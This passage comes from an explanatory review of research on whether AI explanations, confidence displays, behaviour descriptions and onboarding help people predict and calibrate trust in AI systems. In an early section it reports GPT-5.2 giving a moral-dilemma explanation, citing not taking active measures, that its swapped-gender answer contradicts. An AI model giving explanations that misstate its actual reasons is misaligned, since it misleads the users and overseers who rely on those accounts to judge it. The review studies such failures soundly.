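Most of this gain didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude instead of GPT-5. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by two to three points for other families.

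Explanations also helped much more in some kinds of case than in others, with a normalised gain of 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it had the car swerve into the men.

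Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictor models were wrong after reading it, which happened in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is too strong, because an explanation can meet this definition even if all five would also have been wrong without it.

Results for longer answers vary by task too. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had language models summarise news stories and give medical advice. Nobody can predict a whole summary word for word, so the researchers split each explanation into points and checked how many appeared in the next output. When people did the checking, precision for GPT-4 Turbo was 81% to 89% for summaries and 51% to 59% for medical advice.

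The contrast is probably exaggerated. The researchers had told the model to explain its summaries in general terms, such as "include the key event". Almost any competent summary would do that, and a reader could have predicted it without an explanation. In addition, only 57% of the explanations for medical advice were split correctly, compared with 96% for news.

### When people make the predictions

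The predictors in Mayne's study were language models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions before and after seeing its explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

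Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement. They don't report testing whether it could be due to chance, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly for two of the seven kinds of related question. People became much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate, though some of the added confidence may have come from considering the questions a second time.

Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it supplies a rule that applies to the new question. One person read that a national programme provides free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed school lunches. Another read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a convincing detail that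 was irrelevant to the next answer led someone to drop a correct prediction.

Two language models that did the same task gained much more from explanations by GPT-4 and other models, about 15 points for the stronger one and 31 for the weaker. They could decline to guess when they had too little information, which may partly explain the larger gains. On the questions people also answered, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so Mayne's results are weak evidence about human readers.

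### What a system will say and whether it will be right

Even a person who predicts every answer may not know which answers are right. Someone who has noticed that a VQA system often answers "2" to "how many" questions can predict its next answer without looking at the picture, but must count the objects to know whether that answer is right. A person who can't predict the number but knows that the system gets only 46% of counts right is better able to decide whether to use it for counting.

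Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things that a person can understand. They write each as a function of the input:

| What the person understands | Function | Example: a picture of three zebras |
|---|---|---|
| The task | *f*, the right answer | There are three |
| The model's decisions | *g*, the model's answer | It will answer "2" |
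| The model's errors | *z*, which is 1 if *f* and *g* differ and 0 if they agree | It will be wrong |

Counterfactual simulatability concerns *g*, the system's answers. Competence in a subdomain is one minus the average of *z*, the system's error, over the cases in that subdomain. People who already know *f*, the right answers, can work out *z* from *g*, so predicting the system's answers is enough for them to judge its competence. Developers looking for faults in a model often know the right answers, but users who want advice usually don't.

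The paper's main claim is that people need some intuition about the task before explanations can help them spot the model's errors. Intuition here means any relevant knowledge or belief a person brings to the task, whether or not it is correct. Without it, explanations can still help people predict the model's decisions. But once people have seen the model's answer to a case, an explanation of that answer can't further help them judge whether it is right. The proof assumes that the explanation comes entirely from the model and that the model has already made the best prediction it can, so the explanation adds no information that could improve on the answer.

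The researchers illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. A model labels a text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that this string of letters makes the model answer "sports", and can then predict the model's answer to the next text that contains it. But the alien doesn't know what basketball or sport is, so the highlight doesn't help it judge whether the label is correct. A human reader may see that the text is about a company that makes basketballs, and that "business" would be a better label.

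Suppose the alien learns the right label after each text. After enough texts, it could notice that the model often makes mistakes when "basketball" is highlighted near certain other strings, and start to distrust the model there. It would have learned an area where the model is weak without understanding a word. Players of the assembly-line game learned Marvin's weak spots in much the same way. This doesn't refute the proof, which covers a person's understanding of a single case. But because the proof leaves out learning over time, it can't settle whether explanations help people learn where a system is competent.

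The claim is more of an obstacle for users who get no such feedback. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that could help them. People may know which information is relevant, for example that a defendant's race should not affect a prediction of reoffending. They may also know how a detail should affect the answer, for example that more education usually goes with higher income. If their intuition is correct, an explanation that conflicts with it gives them a reason to suspect an error. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) makes the same point, that people detect errors by comparing a correct intuition about the task with what the explanation reveals about the model.

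In another experiment in the 2022 paper, 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a prediction and were told which of the two details had supposedly mattered more. For some participants, the researchers replaced the names "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which left them little basis for their own judgment. These participants agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the names.

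The 70 people who held the expected beliefs about age and education agreed with 91% of predictions when both the answer and the explanation fitted their beliefs, and with 84% when only the answer did. When the answer went against what they would have guessed, agreement fell to 25% or less. They seem to have judged the answer mainly by whether they would have given it themselves. The experiment measured agreement with invented predictions, so it doesn't show whether people caught real errors.

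Mayne's results also show how much *g* and *z* can differ. The explanations that most helped other models predict a model's next decision came with answers that were, if anything, less likely to be correct. The 18 models rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model's confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. But the models' answers were right 57% of the time at high confidence and 68% at low confidence, though they seldom chose "low".

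### Persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide differently when a language model argues for the same answer more forcefully. Half of the 320 participants judged whether a person's income was above a threshold, and the other half judged whether a pupil would pass a class. Each participant saw a short description and a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was right about 70% of the time.

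A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Everyone made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each, and then learned whether they had been right.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more persuasive language did not make people follow the AI more often or decide less accurately. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations was not significant, and extremely persuasive ones had no clear effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

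It may seem odd that people followed a fairly good AI more often without becoming more accurate. But in a choice between two options, with an AI that is right 70% of the time,

change in accuracy = 0.7 × (extra reliance when it is right) − 0.3 × (extra reliance when it is wrong)

If people follow the AI 5 percentage points more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy rises by only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss. The gain is even smaller if the increase is larger when the AI is wrong. Marusich and colleagues found signs of this in an unplanned comparison of cases where the AI had been right with cases where it had been wrong.

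People were more accurate when they felt more confident, especially when judging incomes. No type of explanation noticeably improved or worsened how closely confidence tracked accuracy.

### One case or the whole model

The explanations discussed so far each cover a single answer. A general description of how the model works might better prepare people for new cases, because they wouldn't have to generalise from individual ones. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared the two approaches by reanalysing their own earlier studies of loan and hiring decisions, with 146 and 96 participants.

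Some participants saw how much each detail of an application, such as income or credit history, had contributed to the AI's recommendation. Others saw rules or a summary of how the model behaved. Everyone also saw how confident the AI was. The following percentages are estimates from the regression coefficients that Cau and Spano report for cases where the AI was right:

| Displayed confidence | Explanation of the whole model | Explanation of the single case |
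|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% decided correctly | 59% decided correctly |
| High | 73% decided correctly | 81% decided correctly |

The confidence figure affected decisions much more than the kind of explanation did. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, while an explanation of a single case multiplied them by 1.46.

But when the AI is right, deciding correctly just means agreeing with it. The table shows that people agreed more often when the AI was confident or explained the single case, not that they could tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. In the loan study, the confidence figure couldn't have helped them do that, because the researchers had balanced the cases so that the AI was right as often with low confidence as with high. Anyone who followed the confident recommendations more readily would also have accepted more wrong ones.

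When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect of the explanation seemed to depend on how much the person enjoys effortful thinking. Explanations of single cases reduced overreliance from about 28% to 11% among people who don't particularly enjoy it, but overreliance rose from 17% to about 24% among those who do. Cau and Spano suggest that the more analytical participants may have convinced themselves to accept the AI's reasons.

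This result is fragile. It comes from only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two kinds of people is barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's regression table, whose coefficients imply overreliance of 62% to 81% in the hiring task.

The comparison between single-case and whole-model explanations is also imperfect. In the loan study, the "whole-model" explanations were Anchor rules, which state conditions under which the model would nearly always give the same answer as it gave in the case at hand. Such a rule covers only similar applications. Cau and Spano also didn't ask participants to predict the AI's recommendation for the next applicant, a task where a general description ought to help more than an explanation of a single case.

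## Stating the system's accuracy for the kind of case at hand

A developer who has tested a system on different kinds of case knows where it is weak and can state its accuracy next to each answer, for example that it is right 20% of the time on pictures like this one. Users then only have to believe the figure and act sensibly on it, rather than work out the weakness from the system's explanations.

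A simpler option is to state the system's overall accuracy, and people respond to that. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) tested people with an AI that was right 90% of the time. They agreed with it less often when the researchers falsely told them it was right 60% of the time. But even people who knew the true figure scored only 65%, when they would have scored 90% by agreeing with every recommendation.

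An overall figure also doesn't help people tell which answers to trust. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a simulator, with a computer aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continual updates on its confidence. They had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the first group.

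In Lee and See's terms, those pilots gained temporal specificity, because they could adjust their trust from one moment to the next. Telling people which parts of a task a system does badly is meant to give them functional specificity.

### Hotel reviews, satellite images and birds

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested behaviour descriptions, which state how well a system performs on a named group of cases. One example is that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. The descriptions don't explain why the system makes these mistakes. Cabrera and colleagues think descriptions should be short, help people decide what to do, and cover only common or serious weaknesses, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

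It would be better to fix the weakness, but developers often can't. Retraining a model to remove one kind of mistake may introduce others, and the extra data may be expensive or hard to find.

In the experiment, 225 online workers each did one of three tasks. They told real hotel reviews from fake ones, sorted satellite images into ten classes, or identified birds from ten species. On each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers with behaviour descriptions. Everyone labelled 30 cases. The researchers simulated the AI so they could set exactly how often it was wrong.

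| | Main group | Weak group 1 | Weak group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| AI right on | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviews | All kinds | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | All kinds | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | All kinds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The descriptions appeared only on the ten weak cases. For a review, the description gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review. For an image, it gave how often the AI confused the two classes.

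On the reviews, people working alone were right 56% of the time, and people with the AI and descriptions did about 14 percentage points better. They still scored below the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI every time. On the satellite images, people alone were right about 90% of the time, and neither form of help made a significant difference. On the birds, people with descriptions did about 8 points better than people alone, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). Their average was also higher than the AI's accuracy.

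These gains include the benefit of seeing the AI's answers. Comparing people who saw both the answers and the descriptions with people who saw only the answers isolates the effect of the descriptions, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups on any of the three tasks. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that behaviour descriptions can significantly improve people's accuracy with an AI, which is a stronger claim than their overall scores support. With 25 people per group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

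### Correcting the AI where it is weak

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from the woodpeckers. The AI got four out of five of these wrong, and people who saw its answers did significantly worse than people working alone. So people could tell the two species apart, but many followed the AI anyway. Those who also saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. Behaviour descriptions are meant to produce this improvement, and they did so in one of the six weak groups.

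Cabrera and colleagues offer different reasons for the other tasks. People were so good at the satellite images that they noticed the AI's mistakes without a warning. On the reviews, they did little better than chance, so knowing that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them find the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected an AI's wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A warning is most useful to someone who would otherwise follow the AI but could do better alone.

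However, the explanation for the reviews is incomplete. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer is right on 80% of them. Participants could have followed the AI on the main group and reversed its answer on both weak groups. They would have been right on 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%, without reading any of them, but they scored about 70%.

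They probably took the low figure as a reason to judge the review themselves, which few of them could do well. A sentence such as "the opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this" might have worked better. Cabrera and colleagues suggested that future studies test descriptions that propose another answer.

The researchers also made the task easier by marking the cases where the system was weak. People who learn about a system's weak spots in advance have to match each new case to what they learned, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) found signs that this is difficult.

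### Relying more on the AI elsewhere

Cabrera and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people who saw descriptions on the weak cases seemed to rely more on the AI for the other 20, where it was nearly always right. Compared with people working alone, people with only the AI's answers did about 13 or 14 points better on the main group of reviews, and people who also saw descriptions did about 20 points better. The researchers suggest that an AI seems more reliable when its mistakes fall into groups that people can predict.

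This would be a benefit, because the absence of a warning would also be informative. But the difference between people with and without descriptions was not significant for the main group on any task, and it was only about one point for satellite images. Cabrera and colleagues call this effect the more consistent of the two. The woodpecker effect is better supported, because the same comparison was significant there.

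Participants also rated how helpful the AI was, how likely they were to use it again, and how much they trusted it. The researchers expected descriptions to raise all three ratings, but none changed significantly. This doesn't necessarily count against the descriptions, since someone who learns to doubt the AI about woodpeckers and trust it more about other birds may well give it the same overall rating as before.

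People needed some practice with the descriptions. On the reviews, the two groups with an AI started with similar accuracy, and the group with descriptions later became more accurate than the other. Its accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per case, or 18 points over the whole session. On the birds, accuracy with descriptions rose half as much.

Some people noticed a weak spot without any description. One participant who saw only the AI's answers about birds commented that the AI usually got the broad type of bird right but could get the species wrong. This comment covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, so it is more general than either of the researchers' descriptions, and it would also have helped with other similar-looking species.

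The experiment probably exaggerates how much descriptions would help with a good system. Participants heard that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases, because the researchers needed enough weak cases in a short session. An AI that is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 30% of weak ones reaches 90% overall only if about one case in 13 is weak. In the experiment, one case in three was weak. Correcting the weak cases would therefore add only about a quarter as much to overall accuracy in ordinary use. But people may pay more attention to warnings they seldom see.

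### Accuracy for similar individuals

To write a behaviour description, someone first has to find a group of cases on which the system is weak. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) automated this step for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $80,000 a year. The model, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used census data on 196,665 people in California, including age, education, type of employer and weekly hours, and was right about 80% of the time for people it hadn't been trained on.

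To find its weak spots, the researchers trained a separate decision tree on its mistakes:

1. They ran the forest on its training data and labelled each person by whether the forest had predicted their income correctly.
2. The forest was right about 90% of these people, so the researchers balanced the data to contain as many wrong predictions as right ones.
3. They trained a single tree to tell the two apart. Such a tree asks a series of questions about a person, and the answer to each determines the next. People who take the same route end up in the same final group, called a leaf.
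4. For each leaf, they calculated the share of people whose income the forest had predicted correctly.

A participant then saw the forest's prediction, its overall accuracy of 80%, and its "accuracy for similar individuals", which was 82.5% in one example. People counted as similar if the tree had put them in the same leaf.

An accuracy figure is less informative than a behaviour description because it doesn't name the group of cases it covers. The tree had 517 nodes, which means 259 leaves if every question had two possible answers. Participants never saw which details had put a person in a given leaf. They could use the figure for the case in front of them, but they couldn't learn from it that the model was bad at, say, judging the incomes of older people with long working hours. If the figure were removed, they would have little basis for judging when the model was likely to be wrong.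 The researchers considered showing the route through the tree but decided it might overwhelm people.

The tree was also only moderately good at identifying whether the forest was right or wrong. It was correct 66% of the time, while guessing on balanced data would give 50%. It learned from the forest's mistakes about people in the forest's own training data, and the forest may make different mistakes about new people.

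### The income experiment

In the experiment, 272 people judged 10 practice cases and then 40 cases for a bonus. They learned after each case whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 |
| AI's answer | 0.790 |
| Answer and overall accuracy (stated once, at the start) | 0.796 |
| Answer and the AI's confidence in it | 0.825 |
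| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 0.815 |

People alone were almost as accurate as the AI, much as in the worked example near the beginning, where knowing the AI's average accuracy didn't help. Here, people who knew the AI's overall accuracy scored just 0.6 points more than people who saw only its answer. People who saw its confidence, which in a random forest is the average probability that the trees assign to the predicted answer, scored 3.5 points more than the answer-only group. People who saw its accuracy for similar individuals scored 2.5 points more, or one extra right answer in 40.

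Behzad and colleagues compared scores only with those of people who had no AI. Showing the AI's confidence and showing its accuracy on similar cases each produced a statistically significant gain over that group. The published standard errors suggest that, compared with showing the AI's answer alone, the gain from confidence is of borderline significance and the gain from similar-case accuracy could easily be due to chance.

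They also conclude that showing accuracy for similar individuals helps people calibrate their trust slightly better than showing confidence does. But the difference was not significant, and the group that saw confidence had the higher average score, so the study gives no good reason to use the extra tree instead of the simpler confidence figure.

### When the figure is misleading

The results on the eight cases that the AI got wrong are the most informative part of this experiment. The researchers chose four cases in which the confidence and the similar-case accuracy were both below 80%, which was a useful warning. In the other four, both figures were above 80%, which made a wrong answer look safe.

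The coefficients in the paper's regression tables let us estimate how often a typical participant followed the AI in each situation. These estimates are for a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right.

| | Answer only | With confidence | With similar-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| AI wrong, figure low | 61% | 49% | 47% |
| AI wrong, figure high | 85% | 94% | 91% |

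Both kinds of figure reduced overreliance when low and increased it when high. Across all the AI's wrong answers, neither kind significantly changed overreliance, so most of the gain in accuracy came from people following more of the AI's right answers.

Whether showing the accuracy figures helps or harms people on cases where the AI is wrong depends on which cases the researchers chose. If most of a system's mistakes come with low figures, people will catch more of them than they did here, but if most come with high figures, showing the figures will do more harm than good on those cases.

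The first column also shows that people who saw no figures followed 85% of the wrong answers on which the model was overconfident, but only 61% of the other wrong answers. People seem to have found the model's most confident mistakes convincing too, so a high figure reinforces an error that they were already likely to make.

Even an accurate figure can be unhelpful if the user has information that the system lacks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that better-calibrated confidence scores have not always led to better decisions, and gives this as one explanation. Suppose an AI shows 70% confidence on a hundred cases and is right on 70 of them. It might be right on 25 of the 50 cases where the user feels sure of their own answer, and on 45 of the other 50. The figure is correct overall, but 20 points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second.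 To be useful to this person, it would have to be accurate at each level of their confidence.

Explaining the uncertainty may not add much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Among those who saw no explanation, the difference was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

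### Uncertainty marked on parts of an answer

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some right and some wrong, so a single figure for the whole answer may be too coarse. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested what happens when an interface shows uncertainty in more detail. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before they decided.

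There were 48 people in each of four groups. The first group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with the model's own percentage estimate for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The fourth saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model had been less likely to choose.

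| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words were meant to make people more careful, but they made people follow the model significantly more often, and by almost the same amount when it was right (5.9 points) as when it was wrong (5.6). Since half the model's answers were wrong, the two increases roughly cancelled out.

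The diagram instead led people to check less. Those who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Both groups agreed with the model about equally often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the percentages as a substitute for checking. This is worrying because the percentages came from the same model as the answer.

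The diagram and the single figure also made people significantly less confident in their own answers. The diagram's effect on their confidence in the AI is unclear because the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages. People who saw the diagram have the least confidence of all four groups in one set and the most in the other.

The groups differed in more than the amount of detail. The displays looked different, and the per-word figures came from the model's probabilities, whereas the other two came from asking the model to state its confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as a fair picture of how such systems work in practice, but the diagram's layout, rather than the amount of detail, could have caused the drop in checking.

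The experiment also gave the displays little chance to improve accuracy. The researchers did not choose answers for which the uncertainty was a good guide to correctness, and they balanced the questions by both correctness and level of uncertainty. If high uncertainty was as common among right answers as among wrong ones, paying attention to it could not have helped. One participant complained that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers.

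### Highlighted words in LSAT advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also marked uncertain words and compared this with simpler interventions. Their 400 participants answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On the LSAT questions, the researchers showed right and wrong advice equally often.

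About a hundred people saw the advice with some words highlighted. Red marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those with a probability between 37% and 61%. Participants learned that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how the researchers had measured uncertainty. Another group saw ordinary advice, always followed by the same one-sentence reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context.

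The next table covers LSAT answers where the participant had first disagreed with the advice.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With a standard disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, from 56% to 38%. But people also followed less of the right advice, and although that drop was not significant by itself, it cancelled most of the benefit. Bo and colleagues' main measure, the ratio of the first column to the second, rose from 1.17 to 1.35 with highlighting, which could be chance (p = .2).

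Many people who rejected the AI's wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own, since participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. As with the hotel reviews, they could doubt the AI without being able to find the right answer themselves. Highlighting made no significant difference to LSAT accuracy.

The disclaimer produced the only significant improvement in the ratio, to 1.62 (p = .04). Its wording was identical for good and bad advice, so people couldn't have used it to tell which advice was wrong. If the effect is real, the disclaimer must have prompted them to read more critically. The result needs repeating because each person answered two questions and the study made several comparisons. The improvement did not appear with the bean jars.

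On the jars, highlighting reduced the share of people who moved all or nearly all the way to the model's better estimate from 47% to 30%. People who had seen highlighting also rated the model as less accurate and less helpful than people who had seen unmarked advice did, and said that it had given them less confidence. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they had relied on the wrong answer, whether the model's or their own, than when they had chosen well.

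### An unlikely word and a likely mistake

Word probabilities are a poor guide to accuracy because they measure how likely a model is to produce each word, and a correct word can have a low probability when other words would also be correct. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, show this with computer code. A new function could have many good names, so any one of them has a low probability. A display based on these probabilities therefore highlights the name, even though nothing is wrong with it. In their example, the actual mistake was a "1" that should have been "-1".

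In one study, 30 programmers worked with AI-generated code that contained errors. Highlighting the least probable pieces of code was no better than highlighting nothing. Programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights were based on how likely a programmer was to change each piece.

The researchers made the second kind of highlight by asking nine other programmers to correct the same code and recording which pieces they changed. The 30 participants therefore saw where other people had already found problems. No real tool would have such corrections for newly written code, although Vasconcelos and colleagues think a model could learn to predict edits from large records of programmers' work. The result shows that marks on an answer can help when they point to likely mistakes, but not that a system can produce such marks for its own new answers.

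The approach has also worked outside programming. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a language model to research and compare products, and often accepted its mistakes. When colours marked information that might be wrong, they spotted substantially more mistakes and made better decisions. A doubtful fact about a product is probably easier to check than a doubtful step in reasoning, which may be why the colours helped more there than on the LSAT questions.

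*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for highlighting uncertain passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Some methods judge uncertainty by whether a model makes the same claim each time it answers, so they don't mark a mistake that it repeats every time. In Cabrera's experiment, people had good reason to rely on the AI when no warning appeared, because it was right in 95% of those cases. There is no comparable accuracy figure for the unhighlighted text in a language model's answer.

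## Teaching users the system's weak areas before they start

Developers can teach people where an AI system is weak before they start using it, which researchers call onboarding. This doesn't require an interface that can show warnings beside answers, but users have to remember what they learned and recognise the cases it applies to. Behzad and colleagues found that telling people an AI's overall accuracy beforehand hardly changed their scores. Other researchers have tried to teach people about particular kinds of cases.

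### Lessons from nine examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had people answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, participants could give their own answer or press a button to let an AI answer for them. They couldn't see the AI's answer first, so they had to decide based on what they believed about the AI.

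The researchers first examined a leading question-answering model but found only a few small areas where it was weak. So they used a simulated AI instead, which was always right on some of eleven topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the rest.

Their method for choosing examples assumes that people treat a new case like the most similar examples they remember, and otherwise fall back on what they believed before. The method uses this assumption to estimate how many mistakes someone would still make after seeing a given set of examples. It builds the set one example at a time, adding the one that would prevent the most remaining mistakes. If people learned exactly this way and never applied a lesson too widely, the set would achieve at least 63% of the improvement of the best possible set of the same size.

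Participants worked through nine examples. After answering each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and the ten most important words for that group of questions. Then they wrote a lesson in their own words. A correct lesson identified a topic and whether the AI was good or bad at it. The lessons stayed on the screen during the 15 test questions, so nobody had to memorise them.

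Only 25 of the 50 people in this group wrote correct lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians), too narrow or about the type of question. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant.

Another 50 participants saw 18 examples with highlights from LIME, a method that marks the words that most influenced an AI's output. They answered and wrote lessons for nine of the examples, but saw no contrasting examples and no list of words for the group of examples. Only 14 wrote correct lessons, significantly fewer than among the first participants. Highlights on individual answers were therefore a poor way to teach people which topics the AI was weak on, although the two sets of participants also saw different examples.

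The researchers scored each test answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. In the main group, people who wrote correct lessons averaged 62.8, and those who wrote incorrect ones averaged 53.5. The lessons may not have caused the difference, since people who wrote good ones may have read more carefully. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so someone who gave it questions at random would have scored about 47 on them. On the questions they gave the AI, people with correct lessons scored 53 and people with incorrect lessons scored 50. The gap was much wider on the questions they answered themselves, at 74 to 61.

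Someone who always acted on a full set of correct lessons would have scored close to 100 on the questions they gave to the AI. Mozannar and colleagues note that even people with accurate lessons often didn't follow them. An idealised learner does much better, with four examples raising its accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3% in a simulation with an image-sorting task.

The main group as a whole averaged 58.2, and 50 people who had no teaching averaged 57.6. The untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the result suggests that teaching roughly made up for not seeing the answer. It doesn't show how much teaching would help people who can see the answer, as most users can.

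### How IntegrAI finds and describes regions

Since half of the taught participants could not describe the AI's weak areas correctly, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had an algorithm write the lessons. The algorithm, IntegrAI, looks for groups of cases where people should change how they use the AI:

1. The researchers record how people do the task alone and when they rely on the AI if they have it. For a task about traffic lights, they collected this information on 400 images and trained models to estimate it for the rest.
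2. A neural network places each case in an embedding space, a map in which similar cases lie close together. For images, the map also has places for phrases, so a picture of a highway at night lies near those words.
3. The algorithm proposes a region of the map with a centre *c*, a set of weights *w* and a radius γ. A case at position *e*, with AI advice *a*, belongs to the region if ‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < γ, which means that its weighted distance from the centre is less than the radius. A large weight makes the region strict about one feature of the cases, and a weight near zero makes it ignore that feature.
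4. The algorithm tries two rules for the region, "use the AI" and "ignore the AI", and calculates how much people would gain from each.
5. It repeats the search and counts only what a new region adds to those it has already found. Where regions overlap, the majority of their rules decides.

The gain from a rule in region *N* is

G(*N*) = Σ [ℓ(*y*ᵢ, H₀(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)) − ℓ(*y*ᵢ, H₁(*x*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ))]

The gain is the number of mistakes people would avoid by following the rule. The sum covers every case *i* in the region, where *x*ᵢ is the case, *a*ᵢ is the AI's advice and *y*ᵢ is the right answer. H₀ is a person's answer if they follow their existing habits, H₁ is their answer if they follow the rule, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

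Suppose a region contains 100 pictures of highways at night. People tend to use the AI there and get 70 right, but they would get 80 right if they ignored it. The rule "ignore the AI on highways at night" therefore has a gain of 10. If people already ignored the AI there, the gain would be zero, however bad the AI was.

Each region also has to meet limits on its size, its gain and how many of its cases agree on the best action. In one test without participants, Mozannar and colleagues required a region to hold between 1% and 20% of all cases, have a gain of at least 2, and have the same best action for at least 80% of its cases. Without the limit on agreement, a rule could have a positive gain and still be wrong for many of the cases it covers.

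A language model then describes the region. It gets captions for 15 random cases from inside and five from outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. The algorithm finds the outside case that best fits this sentence and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model for a new sentence. In one illustration, the region is highways at night with no cars. The model did not mention the lack of cars in its first description, because the captions included cars only when they were present. Two rounds later, it described the highway as uncongested.

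During onboarding, people study one region at a time. They first do an example with the AI's help and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the region, the recommended action, how accurate people and the AI are there, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

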